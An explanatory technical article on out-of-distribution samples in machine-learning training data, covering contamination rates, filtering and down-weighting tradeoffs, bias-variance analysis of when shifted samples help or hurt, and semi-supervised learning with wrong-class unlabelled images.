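# Out-of-distribution samples in training data: detecting, down-weighting or keeping them to preserve accuracy

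## Unfamiliar samples in training data and the choice to keep, weight or drop them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) samples in training data are examples from outside the population of cases on which a machine-learning model will be evaluated. They get in when data arrive faster than anyone can check them, for instance when a program downloads every picture that matches a search word. They often lower the model's accuracy on those cases, but a small number of them can raise it. Whoever trains the model has to choose whether to keep them, reduce their influence or drop them, usually without knowing for certain which samples are OOD.

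Fitzpatrick17k, a public set of 16,577 clinical photographs for training skin-disease classifiers, is a typical contaminated dataset. The photographs come from two online dermatology atlases, and the labels, which cover 114 diagnoses, come from their captions. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) asked 933 medical crowd workers to check the dataset. The workers judged 613 images (4%) to be off-topic, including laboratory equipment, diagrams and photographs too blurred to show any skin condition. They judged 5,346 images (32%) to have a clearly wrong diagnosis. The 4% figure is more reliable than the 32%, because dermatologists who rechecked a sample agreed with 96% of the crowd's off-topic judgements but only 67% of the label errors it found.

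### Terms

The target distribution is the distribution of inputs and labels on which people will judge the model's accuracy. For Fitzpatrick17k, it would be photographs of skin conditions, each with the right diagnosis. A training sample is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the target distribution and OOD if it comes from any other. Because the distribution covers the input and the label together, a sharp photograph of eczema labeled "psoriasis" is OOD, and so is a diagram.

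Whether a training set is clean or contaminated depends on the target data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *WebVision Database*, collected 2.4 million pictures by searching Google and Flickr for the 1,000 class names of ILSVRC 2012, a standard set of hand-checked images. They trained the same kind of network on each set. On the hand-checked test images, the network trained on hand-checked data put the right class among its top five guesses 79.8% of the time, against 70.4% for the web-trained network. On web images, the web-trained network did better, with 77.9% against 74.6%. Its training set was almost twice as large, which may explain part of its lead.

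The contamination rate is the fraction of a training pool that is OOD:

$$r = \frac{N_{OOD}}{N_{ID} + N_{OOD}}$$

The contamination rate in web data varies widely from class to class. Human checkers accepted 199 of 200 pictures for "tractor" in WebVision and only 24 of 200 for "lighter". Albert, Ortego and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data*, manually checked three random samples of 2,000 images from the first 50 WebVision classes. On average, 70.3% of the labels were correct, 24.4% of the images showed something outside all 50 classes, and 5.3% belonged to another of the 50 classes. Albert and colleagues use the term OOD only for the 24.4%. Under the wider definition, which counts both groups, the contamination rate is about 30%.

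OOD samples are called near-OOD if they resemble the target classes and far-OOD if they plainly do not. CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, is the usual example. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, classes pictures of other everyday objects, such as bottles and apples, as near-OOD for CIFAR-10. Handwritten digits and surface textures are far-OOD, and detectors generally find them more easily.

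Unfamiliar samples also differ in whether the shift is in the inputs or in the labels attached to them. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, while the distribution of labels for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Conditional shift, which the paper calls semantic shift, is a change in $P(y \mid x)$. The paper's example of covariate shift is a picture of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, where the other pictures show dogs on grass. The label "dog" is still correct. The eczema photograph labelled "psoriasis" is a case of conditional shift. Covariate-shifted samples have correct labels for inputs that the target distribution seldom produces, so a model flexible enough to fit both these and the usual inputs may lose little accuracy by training on them. If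 the samples are conditionally shifted, flexibility only helps the model fit the wrong labels. Diagrams with a diagnosis attached fit neither definition neatly, since the target distribution contains no diagrams and so has no correct label for one.

Papers differ on what counts as out-of-distribution (OOD). *OpenOOD v1.5* counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution because a blurry dog is still a dog, whereas *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) counts rotated and blurred training images as OOD.

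Most research called "OOD detection" is about recognizing unfamiliar inputs after training, so that the classifier can decline to answer them. A miss at that stage affects one answer, but missing an unfamiliar sample in the training data changes the model used for every input. Detection in training data also often has to happen before a model trained on clean data is available.

### What training minimises

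Training adjusts a model's parameters to make its average loss small. The loss $\ell$ is a number that grows with the gap between the model's prediction $f(x_i)$ and the label $y_i$, and the average runs over all $N$ training samples:

$$\hat L(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Nobody wants a low loss on the training set for its own sake. The quantity of interest is the true loss on the target distribution, $L_{target}(f)$, and the training average stands in for it. If a fraction $r$ of the pool is OOD, the expected value of the average for a given model is

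$$(1-r)\,L_{target}(f) + r\,L_{OOD}(f)$$

so training looks for a compromise between two tasks. The compromise does no harm where one model is best at both, and it does more harm the further apart the two best models lie.

An estimate's error can come from bias or variance. Bias is the average error that remains however many samples are used. Variance is the scatter that comes from drawing one particular finite sample. Suppose a clinic wants to estimate the average width of a kind of lesion in its patients, but 30% of its records come from a second hospital where the lesions are 2 mm wider. The estimate will be 0.6 mm too high on average, whether it uses a hundred records or a million. If the widths of single lesions have a standard deviation of about 5 mm, a hundred records add a random error of about 0.5 mm, and ten thousand records cut that to 0.05 mm. Extra OOD samples can therefore reduce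 variance while adding bias, which is why De Silva and colleagues could prove that a few of them sometimes lower the error on the target.

An unbiased objective is a training loss whose expected value equals the true loss on the target distribution. If we redrew the training set many times and computed the loss of one fixed model on each set, the results would average out to that model's true loss. The ordinary average loss has this property when the training set is clean, but generally not when it is contaminated. An unbiased objective can still be inaccurate on any single training set, because its values may vary widely from one set to another.

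### The possible responses

The simplest response is to keep everything and rely on the ID majority, as Li and colleagues did when they trained on their web pictures with the search words as labels. Filtering removes the suspect samples. Down-weighting leaves them in but multiplies their loss by a factor below one. All of these are choices of the weights $w_i$ in a single formula,

$$\hat L_w(f) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

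where keeping a sample means a weight of one, filtering it means a weight of zero, and down-weighting lies in between.

Relabelling changes $y_i$ instead. It can repair a sample only if the correct class is in the label set, which was true of about 18% of the bad images in the audit by Albert and colleagues (5.3 of 29.7 percentage points). For the rest, they replace the label with a roughly uniform distribution over all classes, which trains the model towards an undecided prediction. Another option is to correct the objective so that its expected value matches the target loss again. The classic tool for covariate shift is the importance weight, the ratio of a sample's probability under the target distribution to its probability under the training distribution.

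Filtering out OOD samples is the safe choice when the detector is perfect and the samples are strongly misleading. But if a few OOD samples can lower the target error, even perfect removal loses that benefit. De Silva and colleagues found that when they knew which samples were OOD, a suitable weighting let the error keep falling as they added more OOD samples. They call this setting idealistic, since nobody knows which samples in a real dataset are OOD.

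### Learning from unlabelled pools

Much of the evidence on contamination comes from semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a small labelled set together with a large unlabelled one. The most common technique is pseudo-labelling, which uses the model's own prediction on an unlabelled sample as that sample's training label. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, give the usual rule, which accepts the most probable class as the pseudo-label if its probability reaches a threshold and otherwise leaves the sample out for now. Consistency training also requires the prediction to stay the same when the input is slightly altered, for example by shifting or recolouring a picture. *FixMatch* (2020), a widely used method, combines the two by using the prediction on a mildly altered image as the pseudo-label for a heavily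 altered version of the same image. If the labelled classes are all animals and vehicles, an unlabelled apple can only receive the pseudo-label of an animal or a vehicle, and if the prediction is confident, the model trains on the wrong label. The unlabelled pool may also matter less than it once did, because Zhang, Mai and colleagues found that large pretrained vision models fine-tuned on the labelled images alone often did as well as semi-supervised methods that also used the pool.

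Guo, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments*, review reports that models trained with a contaminated pool of unlabeled data perform worse than models trained with no pool. He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, argue that many such experiments are flawed. The experimenters hold the size of the pool fixed and replace ID images with OOD ones, so a pool of 10,000 that goes from no contamination to 50% gains 5,000 bad images and also loses 5,000 good ones. Either change could explain the fall in accuracy. He and colleagues instead kept the ID images fixed and only added images from unseen classes. They conclude that such images do not necessarily do harm, which is true but understates the harm they measured. On CIFAR-10 with 100 labels, nine of the ten standard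 methods they tested were less accurate with the most contaminated pool than with the clean one, by 2 to 32 percentage points.

In *C-Score*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the same design to compare sources of contamination. They trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 40 labelled images and an unlabelled pool of 50,000, then added 50,000 OOD images to the pool. Near-OOD images from the sister dataset CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 62.5%. Photographs of house numbers, which are far-OOD, lowered it only to 70.5%, a change well within the spread between training runs. They also report no measurable harm from textures, but this is weaker evidence because they had only enough texture images for 10% contamination, and at that level the CIFAR-100 images did almost no harm either.

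### The arithmetic of an imperfect filter

Suppose 30% of a pool of 10,000 samples are OOD, close to the rate Albert and colleagues found, and a detector removes 90% of the OOD samples but also wrongly removes 10% of the ID samples.

| | ID samples | OOD samples | Contamination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 7,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
| Removed | 700 | 2,700 | |
| After filtering | 6,300 | 300 | about 4.5% |

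Filtering also removes 700 good samples, about one in five of all those removed. When the pool has less contamination, good samples make up a larger share of what the same detector removes. At 4% contamination, the share of off-topic images in Fitzpatrick17k, it would remove 360 OOD samples and 960 ID samples from a pool of 10,000, so nearly three quarters of the removed samples would be good.

Real detectors are often weaker than that. Gröger and colleagues ran several on the skin photographs and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random off-topic image as more suspicious than a random proper one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a detector that can remove 90% of the bad images while losing 10% of the good ones would typically score 0.9 or more. The best detector scored about 0.77. Another method, SelfClean, had a lower overall score but did better at the top of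 its list, where 52 of the 100 most suspicious images were off-topic, compared with the 4 that random picking would give. Deleting all 100 without checking them would still remove 48 proper photographs.

A filter's errors are not random either. *Medix* (2025) analyses a filter that works on gradients, the directions in which single samples would move the model's parameters, and uses their median as a reference point. The proportion of OOD samples the filter misses depends on a term that shrinks exponentially with the squared distance between the average ID and OOD gradients. The filter therefore removes most far-OOD samples, and the 300 OOD samples that remain in the example above are likely to be near-OOD, the kind that reduced the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' classifier the most. The proportion of ID samples wrongly removed depends on how contaminated the pool is and how tightly the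 ID gradients cluster, so unusual but valid samples are at the greatest risk of removal.

### Effective sample size

Down-weighting avoids outright deletion, but unequal weights also use up data. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same variance as the weighted set. A weighted average of independent measurements, each with variance $\sigma^2$, has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$, while a plain average of $n$ measurements has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

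$$n_{eff} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If ten samples out of a hundred have weight 10 and the other ninety have weight 1, the weights sum to 190 and their squares to 1,090, so the effective sample size is 190² / 1,090, or about 33. A weighted average over all 100 samples then has roughly the same variance as an unweighted average over 33.

Applying the formula to the filtered pool shows that a small weight may recover little useful data from the flagged samples. If all 3,400 stay in with a weight of 0.1 each, the effective size of the whole set rises from 6,600 to about 7,260. But the effective size of the good samples alone rises only from 6,300 to about 6,430, and the OOD share of the total weight rises from 4.5% to 8.2%. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how far the OOD samples pull the model away from the target. Effective sample size can't determine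 that because it measures variance, not bias.

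## A two-class example: when unfamiliar samples help and when they hurt

De Silva and colleagues analyse a classification problem simple enough that one can calculate by hand how many OOD samples help before they start to hurt. Each input is a single number and there are two classes. For example, the input could be a blood test reading and the classes healthy and ill people. In the target distribution, healthy people's readings are normally distributed with mean $-\mu$ and ill people's with mean $+\mu$, both with standard deviation $\sigma$. The OOD readings come from a second laboratory, whose instrument reads $\Delta$ too high for everyone.

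The classifier is Fisher's linear discriminant, which here reduces to a threshold halfway between the two class averages. It classifies anyone with a reading above the threshold as ill. The best threshold is 0 for the target distribution and $\Delta$ for the second laboratory. A reading between 0 and $\Delta$ indicates illness in one laboratory and health in the other, so this is a case of conditional shift.

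### Pooling the samples

Suppose we have $n$ target readings and $m$ OOD readings, half of them from each class, and don't know which are which. Each class average then uses $(n+m)/2$ readings and has variance $2\sigma^2/(n+m)$. The threshold is half the sum of two such averages, so its variance is $\sigma^2/(n+m)$. The OOD readings also push both averages up by $m\Delta/(n+m)$, and the threshold moves with them. Since the right threshold is 0, its mean squared error is

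$$\text{MSE} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n+m} + \left(\frac{m\Delta}{n+m}\right)^2$$

The first term is the variance and the second is the squared bias. Here are the values for $n=100$, $\sigma=10$ and $\Delta=1.6$, a setting that De Silva and colleagues use in their plots:

| OOD samples $m$ | Contamination rate | Variance | Squared bias | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 19% | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
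| 64 | 39% | 0.61 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.14 |
| no limit | towards 100% | towards 0 | towards 2.56 | towards 2.56 |

The first 24 OOD samples lower the error by a tenth. At 64 the benefit is gone, and with more than 64, discarding them all gives a lower error than keeping them.

The pattern is easier to see in terms of the contamination rate $r = m/(n+m)$, which turns the formula into

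$$\text{MSE} = (1-r)\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + r^2\Delta^2$$

Pooling reduces the error from variance in proportion to $r$ and increases the error from bias in proportion to $r^2$, so a small enough rate lowers the total error. The best rate is $\sigma^2/(2n\Delta^2)$, and at exactly twice that rate pooling and discarding give the same error. In this example, if $\Delta$ is below 0.71, the error keeps falling however many OOD samples we add. If $\Delta$ is between 0.71 and 1, the error falls and then rises, but stays below its starting value. Above 1, too many OOD samples make pooling worse than discarding. Above about 7, even the first pair of OOD readings, one from each class, raises the error.

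More target data makes the dip smaller. At the best contamination rate, the proportional reduction is $\sigma^2/(4n\Delta^2)$, which is about 10% with 100 target samples and 1% with 1,000. De Silva and colleagues found the same tendency in this model and in two image tasks, where the dip was clear with few target samples and shrank or disappeared with many. How many target samples this takes depends on the noise. With $\mu=6$ and $\sigma=16$, they still found a dip at $n=500$.

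The effect on the number of wrong diagnoses is much smaller than the table suggests. With $\mu=5$, the classes overlap so much that even the perfect threshold misclassifies 30.85% of people. Training on the target samples alone gives an expected error of 30.94%, the best pooled set gives 30.93%, and an unlimited supply of OOD samples gives 31.08%. The dip therefore amounts to less than one wrong diagnosis per 10,000 people. This example shows that the effect can occur, but experiments are needed to measure its size in practice.

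### Weighting the samples

If we know which readings came from the second laboratory, we can compute a separate threshold from each source and average the two. The target threshold has mean squared error $\sigma^2/n$. The OOD threshold has variance $\sigma^2/m$ and bias $\Delta$, so its mean squared error is $\sigma^2/m + \Delta^2$. Giving the target threshold a weight $w$ and the other $1-w$ results in

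$$\text{MSE}(w) = w^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + (1-w)^2\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{m}+\Delta^2\right)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives weights in inverse proportion to the two errors, and the lowest possible error is

$$\text{MSE}_{best} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{n}{\sigma^2} + \dfrac{1}{\sigma^2/m + \Delta^2}}$$

With 100 OOD samples, this is 0.78, compared with 1.14 for pooling and 1.00 for discarding. It is below 1.00 for any number of OOD samples and any finite $\Delta$.

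However, the gain is limited. The 100 OOD samples lower the error as much as 28 extra target samples would, and even an unlimited number would match only $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, or 39, target samples. The best weight for a single OOD sample, relative to a target sample, is $1/(1+m\Delta^2/\sigma^2)$. This is 0.28 at $m=100$ and falls as $m$ grows, because adding OOD samples reduces the variance but doesn't average out the bias they share.

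The weight doesn't have to be accurate. With 100 samples from each source, any relative weight between 0 and 0.78 beats discarding. But the data alone are a poor guide to whether a shift is small enough to ignore. The natural estimate of $\Delta$ is the difference between the two thresholds, and its standard error is $\sqrt{\sigma^2/n+\sigma^2/m}$. Rearranging the break-even condition shows that pooling beats discarding exactly when $\Delta$ is smaller than this standard error, and a shift that small can't be detected reliably with these samples. Subtracting the estimated shift from the second laboratory's readings doesn't help either, because the corrected readings give exactly the same threshold as the target samples.

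### The same pattern in neural networks

To check whether the dip occurs outside this model, De Silva and colleagues trained image classifiers on a small, fixed set of target images and increasing numbers of OOD images. They treated all images alike during training, kept the classes balanced, tested only on target images, and repeated most experiments ten times. The classifiers were a small convolutional network and two wide residual networks, a standard design for image recognition.

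In the first experiments, the OOD images were altered pictures of the target classes. The target task was to tell upright birds from cats in CIFAR-10, given 100 training images, and the OOD images were rotated birds and cats. Slightly rotated images lowered the error steadily as more were added. With larger rotations, the error fell at first and then rose. At 60° and 135°, it was higher with 20 OOD images per target image than with fewer. With the small network, adding 50 images rotated by 135° for each target image led to a higher error than adding none. Blurring had a similar effect when the task was to tell frogs from horses. Slight blur helped throughout, while heavy blur lowered the error at first and then raised it. The rotated birds and cats were still correctly labeled, so correct labels don't guarantee that extra samples are harmless, at least when there are few target images.

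They also split CIFAR-10 into five two-class tasks and used one task as the target and another as the OOD source. With birds and cats as the target and ships and trucks as the OOD images, the network has to group ships with one animal and trucks with the other. They tested all 20 ordered pairs and highlighted three in which both types of network showed a dip and then a rise.

Three image collections made for research on distribution shift gave similar results. Rotated MNIST consists of handwritten digits turned by various angles. With ten upright examples of each digit as target data, digits turned by larger angles produced the dip. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. When the target task was to recognise dogs, elephants and horses in photographs, with ten of each, sketches helped at first and then hurt. The dip also appeared when the task was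 to tell birds from planes in photographs from DomainNet, a larger collection of the same kind. In a harder DomainNet task with 40 kinds of animal and only five photographs of each, two of the three OOD styles produced a dip, but the classifier was still wrong about 85% of the time, so the result has little bearing on usable systems.

The exception was CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken pictures of the same ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When De Silva and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images as the target and ImageNet pictures as the OOD data, adding more of the ImageNet pictures kept lowering the error, though more slowly than adding CIFAR-10 images did. This fits the two-class model, in which the error never rises over the range tested if the shift is small enough.

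All these experiments used between 30 and 200 target images. The two-class model predicts the largest benefit from OOD data in this range, because a network trained on so few images has high variance that the extra data can reduce. We can't tell from these experiments how large the dip would be for a classifier with thousands of clean images per class.

### Remedies that do not need to know which samples are OOD

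De Silva and colleagues tried three common ways to improve a classifier without identifying the OOD samples. The target task was again to distinguish birds from cats with 100 images, and the OOD samples were images of ships and trucks.

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, in this case shifted, cropped and mirrored ones. It lowered the error overall, but the error still rose with the number of ships and trucks. Training the network first on 14,000 ImageNet pictures of birds and cats, then fine-tuning it on the contaminated set, also lowered the error but didn't stop it from rising with contamination. The last method was to search for the best training settings separately at each level of contamination. The error still rose, even though the search used a clean validation set, which someone who can't identify OOD samples would not normally have.

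A likely reason is that none of these methods changes which predictions give a low training loss. Augmentation copies the ships as well as the birds. Pretraining gives the network a good starting point, but fine-tuning then fits it to the contaminated data. Different settings change how the network fits the pool but not the mixture in it. In the two-class model, the methods mainly reduce variance and leave the bias in place. Lower variance even brings the break-even point closer, because the OOD samples then have less variance to reduce.

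### A general bound and its rule for the weight

For neural networks there is no exact formula like the one for the threshold, but there is a general upper bound on the error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that minimise a weighted loss:

$$\alpha\,\hat L_{target}(f) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat L_{OOD}(f)$$

The first term is the average loss of classifier $f$ on the $n$ target samples, and the second is its average loss on the $m$ OOD samples. Setting $\alpha=1$ discards the OOD samples, while $\alpha=n/(n+m)$ pools the two sets and weights every sample equally. Because the weights apply to averages, even $\alpha=1/2$ can strongly favor the target samples. With 20 OOD samples per target sample, it gives each target sample 20 times the weight of an OOD one.

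In the form that De Silva and colleagues use, the bound on the target error $E_\alpha$ of the resulting classifier is

$$E_\alpha \le E_{min} + 4\sqrt{\frac{V-\log\delta}{n_{eff}}} + 2(1-\alpha)\,d$$

and it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. $E_{min}$ is the error of the best available classifier. The second term covers the error from having a finite sample. $V$ grows with the flexibility of the set of classifiers, and the effective sample size $n_{eff}$ is $1/(\alpha^2/n+(1-\alpha)^2/m)$ for these weights. The last term covers bias. The distance $d$ has two parts. One measures how differently the two distributions can make a pair of classifiers disagree. The other, $\lambda$, is the combined error on both distributions of the single classifier that does best on the two together.

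Minimising the bound over $\alpha$ gives a rule for the weight. Write $D^2 = 4(V-\log\delta)/d^2$, which is large for flexible classifiers and similar distributions. Then

$$\alpha^* = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n \ge D^2 \\[4pt] \dfrac{n}{n+m}\left(1+\dfrac{m}{\sqrt{D^2(n+m)-nm}}\right) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

So with enough target samples, the rule is to ignore the OOD samples, however many there are. For a classifier of product reviews with 1,600 word features, Ben-David and colleagues put $D^2$ at about 3,130. With 1,000 reviews of the target product type and 10,000 of another type, $\alpha^*$ would be about 0.27. Pooling the data and weighting all reviews equally corresponds to 0.09, so the rule gives each review of the other type about a quarter of the weight of a target review. They also describe a second cutoff, below which there are too few OOD samples to be worth using,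 but that doesn't follow from the formula, which gives OOD samples some weight whenever $n$ is below $D^2$.

To test the rule, they trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods as other sources. The value of $\alpha$ that minimised an approximation to the bound also gave a low test error. As the theory predicts, the best $\alpha$ was higher when they had more target reviews. They had far too little data for the bound's numerical value to be meaningful, so they did not use it to estimate the error.

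That looseness is one reason the bound fails to predict the dip. De Silva and colleagues calculated the bound for the two-class example under pooling and found that it did not follow the dip in the true error, though its shape agreed better with the true error when the shift was large. With 100 target samples, no OOD samples and 95% confidence, the bound is about 2.5, whereas an error rate can't exceed 1 and the dip is about 0.0001. The bias term is also misleading. Because the classes overlap, $\lambda$ is about 0.62 even when $\Delta$ is zero, so the bound includes a penalty for samples from a second laboratory even if its instrument is perfectly calibrated.

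The rule for $\alpha^*$ also discards OOD samples too readily in this example. In the bound, the error from bias grows in proportion to the weight on the OOD samples, and it can exceed the reduction in variance even at the smallest weights. In the exact calculation, the error from bias grows with the square of the weight, so a small enough weight always reduces variance by more than it adds in bias error.

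### Weighting in practice

De Silva and colleagues used the weighted loss to train networks on contaminated sets from PACS and CIFAR-10, this time with the OOD images identified. With $\alpha=1/2$, the error fell steadily on PACS, but not on the CIFAR-10 pairs without augmentation. Searching for the best $\alpha$ improved the results on all three of the pairs they highlight. Augmentation had failed to stop the error from rising when the OOD images were unidentified, but it worked well with the weighted loss. On the pair they tested, even $\alpha=1/2$ then gave a steadily falling error. The weights affected the test error of these networks, though they may matter less in very large networks that fit every training sample.

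They report that the best $\alpha$ was often very close to 1 but never exactly 1, and infer that OOD images always bring some benefit. But their search excluded 1, so it could not have selected that value. The weighted loss did give a lower error than training with no OOD images, which is better evidence of a benefit, though the gain was marginal for very different images.

Networks learn from small batches, and when OOD images greatly outnumber target images, a random batch may contain no target images. De Silva and colleagues therefore fixed the share of target images in each batch at 50% or 75%. Both settings lowered the test error with the best $\alpha$.

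The method requires knowing which samples are OOD and having a separate set of clean target samples for choosing $\alpha$. The first requirement is harder to meet, because labelling every sample in a large pool as ID or OOD would need either hand-checking the whole pool or a reliable detector. A few hundred hand-checked samples could serve as the clean set, and the two-class example suggests that a rough choice of weight is often good enough.

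### Regression with many features

De Silva and colleagues believed in 2023 that nobody had predicted or demonstrated the dip before. But Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, had already derived one for linear regression. In their model, the output is a weighted sum of $p$ features plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The target and the OOD source have different coefficients, and $s^2$ is the squared distance between the two sets. They worked out the error of a model fitted to both sources when the number of samples and the number of features are both large. If the features have the same distribution in both sources, there are three cases:

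- If $s^2 \le \sigma^2 p/(n-p)$, adding OOD samples always gives a lower error than using the target samples alone.
- If $s^2$ is between $\sigma^2 p/(n-p)$ and $\sigma^2 n/(n-p)$, OOD samples help up to a certain number and hurt beyond it.
- If $s^2 \ge \sigma^2 n/(n-p)$, they hurt in any number.

The lower limit is the error of a model trained on the target samples alone, just as the two-class example needs $\Delta^2$ to be no larger than $\sigma^2/n$ for pooling to be safe in any amount. The upper limit arises because, to a model of the target, an OOD sample looks like a target sample with extra noise of variance $s^2$. Above this limit, the noise raises the error more than the additional sample lowers it. With 300 target samples, 100 features and $\sigma=0.5$, the limits for $s^2$ are 0.125 and 0.375. Yang and colleagues simulated this setting and found all three kinds of behaviour in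 the ranges given by the formulas.

They also based a training procedure on the dip, which adds data from the other source in steps and stops when performance drops. In 15 text-classification experiments, it used 65% less computation than ordinary training on both sources, with no loss of accuracy. Because the procedure works on whole sources, it requires a record of which dataset each sample came from, but not a measure of how far that dataset is from the target.

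### When shifted samples are worth more than target samples

In every example so far with an exact formula, the right answer for the OOD source differed from the right answer for the target, and an OOD sample was at most as useful as a target sample. Under pure covariate shift, where only the input distribution differs, an OOD sample can be more useful. *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones* (González and Abu-Mostafa, 2015) showed that training on inputs from a different distribution can give a lower test error than training on inputs from the test distribution, whatever function the model is learning.

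Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Shift is Good* that this is common when the data are a mixture of several components, even if learning one component doesn't help with the others. For example, suppose 90% of test questions are about topic A and 10% about topic B, and the error on each topic is inversely proportional to the number of training samples on it. With $N$ training samples in the same 90:10 proportions, the average test error is proportional to $0.9/(0.9N) + 0.1/(0.1N) = 2/N$. The best split is 75:25, which lowers this to $1.6/N$. Topic A already has so many samples that one more reduces its error only slightly, so replacing some of them with samples on topic B lowers the average error.

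In *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out a similar effect for regression. The target source and an auxiliary source share the same true function, so there is no conditional shift, but the input variance along the $k$-th direction is $k^{-a}$ in the target data and $k^{-b}$ in the auxiliary data. If the gap $g=a-b$ is positive, the auxiliary inputs vary more in directions where target inputs hardly vary, which are the hardest directions to learn from target samples.

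They then asked how fast the best possible method can reduce the error as the number of samples grows, assuming the least favourable function. With $n$ samples from one source and a function of smoothness $s$, the error falls as $n^{-2s/(1+2s)}$ for target samples. For auxiliary samples with $g$ between 0 and 1, it falls faster, as $n^{-2s/(1+2s-g)}$. If $s=1$ and $g=0.5$, the rates are $n^{-0.67}$ and $n^{-0.8}$. So for large $n$, these shifted samples reduce the target error more than the same number of target samples would.

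Combining the sources can also be better than using either alone. Suppose the auxiliary set has $n^{\gamma}$ samples. Wu and colleagues proved that the mixture has a faster rate than both of its parts only if $g>1$ and

$$1-\frac{g}{1+2s} < \gamma < 1$$

Below this range there are too few auxiliary samples to improve the rate, and above it the target samples no longer improve it. For $s=1$ and $g=2$, a target set of 10,000 samples and an auxiliary set of 100 (so $\gamma=0.5$) are within the range. The error of the mixture falls as $n^{-0.75}$, compared with $n^{-0.67}$ for the target samples alone and $n^{-0.5}$ for the auxiliary samples alone. Ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients, is enough to reach the faster rate.

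Not every shift is useful, even when the functions are shared. If $g$ is negative, the auxiliary inputs vary less in the hard directions, and the number of auxiliary samples must grow faster than the number of target samples before they improve the rate. Yang and colleagues also found that, in one family of covariate shifts, a shifted source was at least as useful as an unshifted one when the source was smaller than the target set, but no more useful when it was larger.

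Wu and colleagues also trained a small language model, with 81.5 million parameters, to predict text from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They used 4 to 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the site and added text from six other sources. When the amount of other text grew as the 1.25th power of the amount of Stack Exchange text, the model's error fell faster with the mixture than with either kind of text alone. They saw no such advantage at powers of 0.75 and 1.75, or when word frequencies in the other text nearly matched those in the Stack Exchange text. These results broadly agree with the theory, but a power of 1.25 lies outside the range that the regression formula allows, so researchers can't yet use the formula to decide how much text to add.

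## Unlabelled images from the wrong classes, and weights learned to suppress them

Unlabelled images are easy to collect because nobody has to look at them, but this also means that many pools contain images from the wrong classes. Unlike the second laboratory's readings in the two-class example, these images come without labels, so the model itself assigns any wrong labels they get during training.

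### A test with six animals

*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test of this problem that several later papers copied. The task is to classify CIFAR-10's six animal classes (birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses) using 400 labelled images of each. The unlabelled images come from four classes, all of them animals in the cleanest version. Vehicle classes then replace the animal classes one at a time, until the unlabelled images show only aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks.

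Besides pseudo-labelling, Oliver and colleagues tested several forms of consistency training. The Π-model penalises differences between a network's predictions for two randomly altered copies of an image. Mean Teacher compares the network's prediction with that of a second network, whose parameters are a running average of the first one's. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) searches for the tiny change to an image that would alter the network's prediction most, and penalises the resulting difference.

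They found that adding images from the wrong classes could give lower accuracy than using no unlabelled images at all. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Distribution Mismatch*, repeated the test with code built on that of Oliver and colleagues. They also included temporal ensembling, which averages the network's past predictions for each image. Training on the labelled images alone gave an accuracy of about 76%. The table shows how many percentage points each method gained or lost by comparison:

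| Method | Animals only | Half vehicles | Vehicles only | Vehicles only, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling | +1.7 | −1.3 | −2.3 | −4.3 |
| Π-model | +2.5 | −1.9 | −2.6 | −5.6 |
| Temporal ensembling | +2.1 | −1.6 | −3.0 | −4.3 |
| Mean Teacher | +2.4 | −0.8 | −2.8 | −5.3 |
| VAT | +3.4 | +0.3 | −2.2 | −5.0 |

For the first three columns, Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested each network at the point in training where it did best on a clean validation set. The last column shows networks at the end of training, where the loss is roughly twice as large. Without a good validation set, results are likely to be closer to the last column.

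The objection that He and colleagues raised to such experiments applies here too, because each class of vehicles displaces a class of animals. This affects the comparison between columns, but it can't explain why the labels-only network did better in the vehicles-only columns, since that network had no unlabelled animals either. The training settings are a more plausible explanation. Oliver and colleagues did not re-tune them for this test and warn that doing so might narrow the gap. One of the settings is the weight of the unlabelled images in the loss, and setting it to zero would remove the gap.

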